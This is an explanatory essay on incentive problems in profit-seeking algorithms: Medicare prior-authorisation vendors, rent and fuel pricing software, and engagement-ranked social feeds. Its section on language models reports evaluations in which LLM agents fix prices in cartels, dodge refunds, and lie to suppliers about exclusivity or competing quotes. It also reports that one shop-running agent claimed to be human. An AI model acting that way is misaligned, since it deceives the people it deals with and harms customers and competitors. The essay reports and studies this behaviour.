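Suppose, for simplicity, that a vendor earns 10% of the spending it averts, and two patients each ask for a $5,000 treatment. The treatment would do nothing for the first patient but is worth $20,000 to the second. The vendor earns $500 for refusing either request, but refusing the first saves society $5,000, while refusing the second causes a net loss of $15,000 ($20,000 of lost benefit minus the $5,000 saved).

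Now suppose the vendor must repay the $500 if the patient wins an appeal. If p is the chance of that happening, the vendor expects to earn

500 × (1 − p)

This can't fall below zero, and an approval earns zero. Leaving aside the cost of reviews, repayment alone therefore never makes a bad refusal less profitable than an approval. A fine of F on top of the repayment can, because the vendor then expects

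500 − p × (500 + F)

Suppose that appeals succeed for 80% of needed treatments and 5% of useless ones, and that the fine is $1,000.

| Treatment refused | Patients who appeal | Vendor's expected pay, repayment only | Vendor's expected pay, repayment and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | All | $100 | −$700 |
| Needed | 10% | $460 | $380 |
| Useless | All | $475 | $425 |
| Useless | 10% | $497.50 | $492.50 |

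If every patient appeals, the fine leads the vendor to approve the needed treatment and keep refusing the useless one. If only one in ten appeals, the vendor does better by refusing both, and the fine would have to exceed $5,750 to change that.

An appeal rate of about one in ten refusals is realistic. KFF found that 11.7% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, were appealed in 2023. Nearly 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, although people with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. Appeals may be even rarer under WISeR, because the doctor has to provide the treatment before appealing, without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

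Under WISeR's payment formula, a vendor must repay what it earned from a refusal that is later reversed, but it isn't fined for the delay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article by opponents of the programme, reports that CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". It also describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state with severe back pain. The vendor there refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and he needed another four to get it approved.

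### Why strong incentives can backfire

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides her effort among tasks, only some of which her employer can measure.

A reviewer, for example, can spend an hour looking either for grounds to refuse a request or for evidence that the patient needs the treatment. If both tasks are equally tiring, she will choose the one that pays more. If she is paid for refusals but not for finding genuine need, she will stop looking for need. A larger payment per refusal will make her work harder, but only at finding grounds to refuse.

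On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as her employer asks. Most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus for each piece. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, weak incentives or even a fixed wage may work better than strong ones. In their model, which gives one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, effort moves away from whatever the measure leaves out.

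According to GAO, CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. They therefore gain nothing by refusing needed care and little by finding waste.

Another solution is to measure the neglected task. CMS could ask independent clinicians to re-examine one refusal in ten, chosen at random, and fine the vendor for each mistake they find. If the clinicians caught every mistake in that sample, a fine above $4,500 would make the vendor in the example approve the needed treatment even if no patient appealed. CMS already audits the vendors' decisions, but a poor quality score reduces their payments by only 5% or 10%.

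### Spending as a stand-in for health

An earlier medical algorithm went wrong even though nobody was paid to refuse care. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues described it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American hospitals and insurers used the software to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. It ranked patients by how much their care would probably cost in the coming year, because sick people tend to cost more.

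The researchers compared the rankings with medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be referred, 46.5% of those referred would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

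Obermeyer and his colleagues then trained models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending, and about 27% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. Working with the software's maker, they tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Changing the predicted variable took little effort. The equivalent change in WISeR would be to pay vendors for correct decisions instead of averted spending, but someone would have to check which decisions were correct.

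### Insurers that automated their reviews

Private insurers have had a similar incentive for much longer. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer can keep part of what it doesn't spend on care. In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, which examined how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital.

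UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. When the company tested one automated tool, reviews became faster and refusals more common. According to its internal minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence against the treatment that human reviewers had missed. That could be true, but the rates alone don't show whether the company was detecting more waste or wrongly refusing more requests.

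Two years earlier, the inspector general of the US health department had physicians and coding experts review a sample of the requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers refused in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of these requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

### WISeR's first year

Doctors have provided fewer of the targeted treatments since WISeR began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. WISeR is the likely cause, because TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports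 no significant change in services outside the programme.

Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

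The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and published them in the autumn. According to those records, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients in tears while they waited.

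The payment formula explains only some of these problems. A vendor earns nothing from a pending request, and the programme began only six months after CMS announced it. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was, even though vendors earn nothing from approvals.

CMS sent warnings to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson reports that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona vendor, had sent no decision letters by late February, but said the fault was technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. Hanson also reports that CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns".

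Congress has been divided over the programme. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted its notice creating WISeR to Congress before the programme took effect. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. As of November, a temporary spending law was keeping WISeR running until 11 December. In a 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

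### The case for review

Some of the treatments on the list do little for many of the patients who get them. In a trial published by Bruce Moseley and colleagues in 2002, 180 people with osteoarthritis of the knee had either arthroscopic surgery or a sham operation in which the surgeon only made the cuts. The surgery relieved pain no better than the sham. Some of the Ohio doctors' complaints were about delays to kyphoplasty, in which a surgeon repairs a broken vertebra with cement. Two trials in 2009 found that a closely related procedure worked no better than a sham one, though a later trial found a benefit for recent fractures. The patients who waited were in real pain, but kyphoplasty may not have relieved it.

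CMS has cited an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending. A 2019 review by William Shrank and colleagues reached that figure, but its total included high prices, fraud and $266 billion of administrative complexity. Prior authorisation adds to that complexity. Overtreatment and low-value care accounted for $76 billion to $101 billion a year. For Medicare alone, Health Recon Connect cites an official advisory commission's estimate of $5.8 billion in 2022.

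Prior authorisation can save much more than it costs to run. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied poorer members of Medicare's drug plans whom the government had assigned to plans at random. Requiring authorisation for a drug reduced its use by about 27%. Authorisation requirements saved $96 per member per year in drug spending and added about $10 in paperwork costs. About half of the people who went without the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took nothing, so the full benefit depends on how much they needed the drug.

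Medicare has also saved money through prior authorisation without paying anyone for refusals. In 2014 it began requiring authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, and its regular contractors reviewed the requests. An official evaluation found that spending on the rides fell by roughly three quarters among patients with kidney failure or severe pressure sores, with little sign of harm to their health. WISeR's fees for refusals may therefore be unnecessary, at least where waste is this easy to recognise.

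CMS found a simpler remedy for spending on skin substitutes, the most expensive item on the WISeR list. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, KFF found that skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion Medicare spent on the listed services in 2024. The average payment had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Medicare had been paying a separate rate for each product based on its sales price, so doctors could earn more by choosing an expensive one. In January 2026, it switched to a flat rate per square centimetre, which CMS expected to reduce spending on skin substitutes by about 90%.

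The flat rate, like the carbon charge on the battery, removes much of the profit from waste without requiring anyone to judge each case. It would work less well for steroid injections, which help only some patients but have the same price for all of them.

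## Pricing algorithms in rental, fuel and simulated markets

Better pricing can correct the waste of an empty flat. Suppose a landlord asks $2,000 a month for a flat. That was the right rent last year, but the local economy has slumped and nobody will pay more than $1,800. A tenant would cost the landlord $300 a month in wear and repairs, so every empty month wastes $1,500. If software detects the slump and cuts the rent to $1,750, the landlord earns $1,450 a month and the tenant is $50 better off. In a boom, the same software can raise a rent that is too low, so flats no longer go to whoever applies first.

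*The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, an article from the landlords' association AAMD, defends pricing software on the grounds that a landlord never recovers a day's lost rent, whereas a shop can sell an unsold pair of shoes the next day.

There is good evidence for this benefit. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tracked rents and vacancies in large American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats.

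The recession result is hard to explain unless the software responded faster to falling demand. The recovery result could be explained by a faster response to rising demand or by weaker competition between landlords who used the software.

### When undercutting stops paying

Competition holds prices down because a seller can win customers by charging less than its rivals. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Drivers buy 2,000 litres a day in total, all from the cheaper station, or half from each if the prices match. Each station can charge a high price, which leaves 10 cents a litre after costs, or a low one, which leaves 7 cents.

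| Station A's price | Station B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $100 | $100 |
| Low | High | $140 | $0 |
| Low | Low | $70 | $70 |

If the stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged. So both would charge the low price and earn $70.

Stations that compete every day can retaliate, which can make undercutting unprofitable. If both charge the high price and A cuts its price, A gains $40 that day. If B then charges the low price too, A earns $30 a day less than when both charged the high price, until both return to it. One day of retaliation leaves A $10 ahead, but two days leave it $20 behind.

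The threat works only if A cares enough about later profits. If A values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, even a permanent price war deters a cut only when

30δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 40

which means that δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

The speed of B's response also matters. If B checked prices once a week, A would gain $280 before B noticed, and it would take ten days of retaliation to cancel that gain. If B's software matched the cut within an hour, A would gain less than $2. Software that instantly matches every price cut can therefore remove the reason to cut prices, even though it looks fiercely competitive.

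Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never discuss it. In the example, drivers pay $60 a day more than at the low price, and the stations receive the extra money, so social value doesn't change. Social value falls when higher prices stop trades that would have benefited both sides, for instance when flats stay empty.

### Two programs that learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs would discover this kind of retaliation on their own. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both would charge about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. The programs couldn't communicate, and they started with no knowledge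 of the market.

Two sellers with 15 prices each can produce 225 pairs of prices. For every pair, a program keeps a score for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, making 3,375 scores in total. A score estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In the researchers' main experiment, the program updates the score for the price it has just charged as follows:

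new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

The last term is how a program learns about retaliation. Suppose it normally earns 0.33 per period and the high price has a score of 6.6. A price cut earns 0.40 immediately, but the rival then retaliates, and the best score in the new situation is only 6.2. The program therefore values the cut at 0.40 + 0.95 × 6.2, or 6.29, which is less than 6.6. (These scores are illustrative.)

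At first the programs choose prices at random, which lets them try everything. They gradually experiment less and charge the price with the highest score more often. Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times and measured the result by

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged 0.85 and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

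High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's total profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% or 4%.

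The programs priced almost competitively when the researchers removed their memory, which made retaliation impossible. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later profits counted for much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. Adding sellers also weakened the collusion, but the gain was still 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

### German petrol stations

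Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on the stations' profit margins. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. A station might adopt the software because its market was already changing. To allow for this, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

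In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with only two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted an algorithm. If both did, margins rose by 28%, or a little over 2 cents a litre on a margin of 8 cents.

Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software had only improved demand forecasts. The increase also began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other. But the researchers inferred adoption from the prices themselves and could not see how the software worked.

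### Landlords with the same software

Landlords can coordinate more directly if one company recommends rents to all of them. RealPage, the largest such company in the United States, has software that covers about 4.2 million rental homes. It bought its main rival, Lease Rent Option (LRO), in 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers accept 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommendations.

The software could recommend the rent that earns each landlord the most, or the rents that earn its customers the most as a group. The second set would be higher. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the buildings in their data raise rents by 1%, they lose only 1.3%, because tenants have fewer alternatives.

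The researchers compared neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same software, to separate coordination from better forecasting. If the software only responds to demand, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more buildings adopt it. Under coordination, rents should rise while occupancy falls, which is what they found. The share of buildings using the other company's software made no clear difference.

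Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so they also built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. The model fitted the data better with users of the same software maximising their combined profit than with each landlord maximising its own. They found no clear sign of coordination between RealPage's customers and LRO's before the merger.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in these buildings in 2019. They put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on 4.2 million homes comes to about $1.3 billion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the effect of coordination at $70 a month, and more than $3.8 billion in total, in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. These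 estimates depend heavily on how readily tenants would move to a rival building.

An article from PYMNTS draws on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the $25 figure is small. When nearly every building is full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals because the rivals have few empty flats, so landlords gain little by coordinating. The article adds that a landlord may sensibly keep a flat empty for a while in case someone offers more, so vacancies alone don't show collusion.

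Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their test describes rents but can't show how the software produced them. Pooling private information can change rents even if nobody colludes, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are investigating this possibility in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. The same software may also have both effects. A landlord profits both from filling flats in a slump and from competing less in a boom, so has no financial reason to want software that does only the first.

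### Language models that set prices

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the Q-learning programs with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and profits, and wrote notes on its plans to read on its next turn. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

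Prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small changes in the prompt's wording. One version included a reminder not to undermine profitability. Another encouraged aggressive strategies and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were higher with the first version, and the models' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

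In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an LLM agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent's tasks include ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

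Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made just over $8,000 on average in the solo test in early 2026 and formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World, it also avoided paying refunds and got a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy from no one else.

Its successors have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other deceptive tactics. It also performed worse, perhaps partly because it reasoned so long at its highest effort setting that it had to condense its memory more often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena. The model also lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a separate business simulation,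 it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 each, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The price cut saved customers only a cent, but it shows that a cartel of LLM agents, like a human one, can fail because a member undercuts the agreed price.

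The agents had unusually strong reasons to behave badly. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes Arena instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Agents might also behave differently if they recognised that the customers and suppliers were simulated.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and instructions to "generate profits" (quoted by Willison). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The shop became profitable with newer models and better tools, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that it still struggled with legal rules and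 manipulative customers. At one point, the agents running it were ready to agree on a future price for onions, a kind of contract that the United States banned in 1958.

The shop had no competing agent to fix prices with, so it can't show whether cartels like the Arena's would form in a real market.

### Slow learning and dissimilar rivals

Economists including Kai-Uwe Kühn, Steven Tadelis and Ulrich Schwalbe have doubted that algorithms would collude much in practice. One reason is that learning is slow. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would take eight years, during which costs, competitors and customers would all change.

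However, the programs began raising prices long before their strategies settled, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training would carry over by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with a particular rival. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. GPT-4 needed only 300 periods, presumably because its training data already covered price wars.

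Differences between sellers are a stronger objection. The programs in the main experiment were identical, and Calvano and colleagues accept that this may have made coordination easier. Unequal costs did little to stop it, as the profit gain was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. Random entry and exit by a competitor had a larger effect, reducing the gain to below 60% and making many price cuts profitable. The American rental data also support the objection, since landlords seemed to coordinate only with users of the same software.

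The design of the software also affects prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared two kinds of pricing program in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged kept prices high, while those that also worked out what they would have earned at other prices set prices much closer to competitive levels. A program that learns better may therefore collude less, at least if, like these, it doesn't take retaliation into account.

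LLM agents from different companies can agree on a price by email, as they did in the Arena. They then don't have to learn to coordinate with an unfamiliar program, but their emails leave a written record of an agreement, which is what regulators look for when they enforce competition law.

### What the law covers

American law bans agreements to fix prices but generally allows tacit collusion. Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024. In a November 2025 settlement with the department, RealPage agreed to stop using rival landlords' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

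The court in the tenants' case judged the alleged scheme under the "rule of reason", which requires the tenants to show both that competitors agreed on prices and that the agreement harmed competition overall. Under a stricter standard, proof of the agreement is enough. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including the lack of direct communication between landlords, their freedom to reject recommendations, and the absence of any way to punish those who did. A court in Washington state applied the stricter standard to similar claims against Yardi, a smaller software company.

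Two states passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. New York's, which took effect that December, bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, even if the data are public. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits using or supplying a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also helps lawsuits over these practices survive a motion to dismiss.

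These rules fit an intermediary like RealPage, which collects competitors' data, but they fit Calvano and colleagues' programs poorly. Those programs belonged to separate sellers, used only prices that both could see, and never made an agreement. A ban on responding to rivals' prices would cover them, but it would also stop a shop from matching a competitor's discount.

Calvano and colleagues suggest testing the software instead. A regulator could demand a copy of each firm's program, run the copies in a simulated version of the market, and force one copy to cut its price. If the other copies retaliated and prices then returned to their old level, the regulator would have evidence of collusion that it could never get by experimenting on human managers.

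## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Most social media users pay nothing, so platforms earn money by holding their attention and selling some of it to advertisers. The software that chooses which posts users see is a profit-seeking AI that is already used across whole societies. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, with a typical user spending more than two hours a day on the platforms.

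### From advertising to the order of posts

A social media platform can show more advertisements to users who scroll for longer. If it shows one after every five posts, a user who scrolls through 200 posts a day instead of 150 sees ten more. So the platform trains software to predict how each user will react to each available post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Engagement includes likes, replies, shares and time spent looking.

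Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in spring 2023. The software predicted ten reactions to a tweet, multiplied the probability of each by a weight, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from you and a 1% chance of a reply. From these two reactions it scores

10% × 0.5 + 1% × 13.5 = 0.185

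A post insulting a politician you support might have only a 3% chance of a like but a 5% chance of an angry reply. It scores 0.69, so the feed shows it to you first.

The formula also subtracted 74 times the chance that you would ask to see less of this kind of thing. Few people make that request, but even a small chance of it lowers the score a lot. If the chance is 0.5%, the insult's score drops to 0.32, which still beats the photo's. If it is 1%, the insult falls below the photo.

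Predicted engagement is a proxy objective for advertising revenue, which it tracks fairly well, and for what users want to see. The second use assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

### Scrolling for longer than you meant to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

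In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The other self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the feed:

- v is the average value of a post while the user is still interested, where 1 is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
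- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post tempts her impulsive self into viewing another. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

Her interest lasts for 1 / (1 − q) posts on average. Impulse then carries her through another p / (1 − p) posts, which are worth nothing to her and use up time. So on average

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

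value of the visit = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

The impulsive scrolling adds to the first line and subtracts from the second. The table uses illustrative figures, with v at 1.5.

| Feed | Posts viewed per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Holds her interest for 10 posts, no moreishness | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for 15 posts, no moreishness | 15 | 7.5 |
| Holds her interest for 10 posts, then 5 more on impulse | 15 | 0 |
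| Holds her interest for 10 posts, then 6 more on impulse | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

When a platform tries out the second and third feeds, both lengthen the visit from 10 posts to 15, although one makes the visit better and the other makes it worthless. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to please its users, but even such a platform can't use the length of a visit to tell the two feeds apart. A platform that only wants to sell advertisements has little reason to try to distinguish them, because it shows three advertisements with either feed.

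In the last row, the user foresees that she will waste more time than the visit is worth, so she stops visiting. The platform loses money when she leaves, which gives it only a weak reason for restraint. When moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the feed that maximises engagement leaves her with a value of exactly zero, and the platform has no reason to leave her any better off.

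Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more tempting posts are also better, adding them helps the user at first and harms her only beyond a certain point.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for them. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This second feed already reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison isolates what the ranking adds. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

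The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings varied within that feed.) They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

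For each tweet, the researchers asked whether the participant wanted to see others like it. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's randomised tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement therefore seems to have been an acceptable proxy for what people wanted from most tweets, but a bad one for political tweets.

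One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets shown to each participant and keeping the ten that the participant most said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other.

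This result might not hold on a real platform, which could choose from thousands of tweets and might find polite ones from the other side. The researchers also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. It cut hostility sharply without showing people more tweets from their own side.

### Do ranked feeds change people's politics?

A bad mood after reading an angry tweet may not last. For a much larger experiment in the autumn of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months around the American presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely differed from those of users who kept the ranked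 feed.

The chronological feed showed Facebook users fewer uncivil posts, but it showed users of both platforms more material from untrustworthy sources. In related experiments, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on people's opinions.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that ranking quickly polarises its users, but they can't rule out slower or wider effects. Each experiment changed the feeds of a small share of users, leaving everyone else's unchanged. If ranking makes politicians and journalists write angrier posts because those posts reach more people, users with chronological feeds read the angrier posts too.

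Later experiments on X did find effects. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards more conservative opinions on some issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched from ranked to chronological did not move in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the ranking stopped. That could help explain the 2020 results, because those experiments mostly turned ranking off for people who had used it for years. But neither switch on X made people dislike the other party more.

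During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. These effects are small, but they followed only ten days of reordering.

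### A product its users would pay to abolish

The harm to users described so far comes from impulse. Social media can also leave users worse off when each of them chooses sensibly.

Take a campus of 1,000 students and measure everything against a world without the platform. A student who uses it along with everyone else is $30 a month worse off, perhaps because she used to spend that time with friends. If she alone stays off it, she misses the invitations and the jokes and is $80 worse off. If nobody uses it, she loses nothing. (The figures are illustrative.)

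She would pay up to $50 a month to keep her account, because −$30 is better than −$80. If the firm charges $40, everybody pays. In the notation used earlier, the firm's profit P is $40,000, ignoring its costs. The students lose $70 each, so E is −$70,000, and

V = 40,000 − 70,000 = −30,000

An economist who asked the students what they would pay for access would conclude that the platform gives them $50,000 of benefits a month. That estimate omits the harm each user does to non-users by being on the platform. More willpower wouldn't help the students, because any student who left on their own would lose another $10.

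The firm can also charge more by making it worse to be left out. If a new feature lowers the value of being left out from −$80 to −$100, each student will pay up to $70 for a platform that is no better than before. As possible examples, Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account, and X, which hides full threads from them.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students, in three situations, how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real offers depended on the answers, so exaggerating could cost a student money.

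| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked other participating students to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These figures are averages, and in the last situation 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. The TikTok figures are close to those in the campus example. If a user is $24 worse off because TikTok exists and would need to be paid $55 to quit by herself, then being the only one without it must make her about $79 worse off.

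The researchers ran the same test on map apps, where missing out should matter much less. Students placed a clearly positive value on having the apps around, so a general dislike of phones or technology firms doesn't explain the social media results. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it mainly because they feared missing out.

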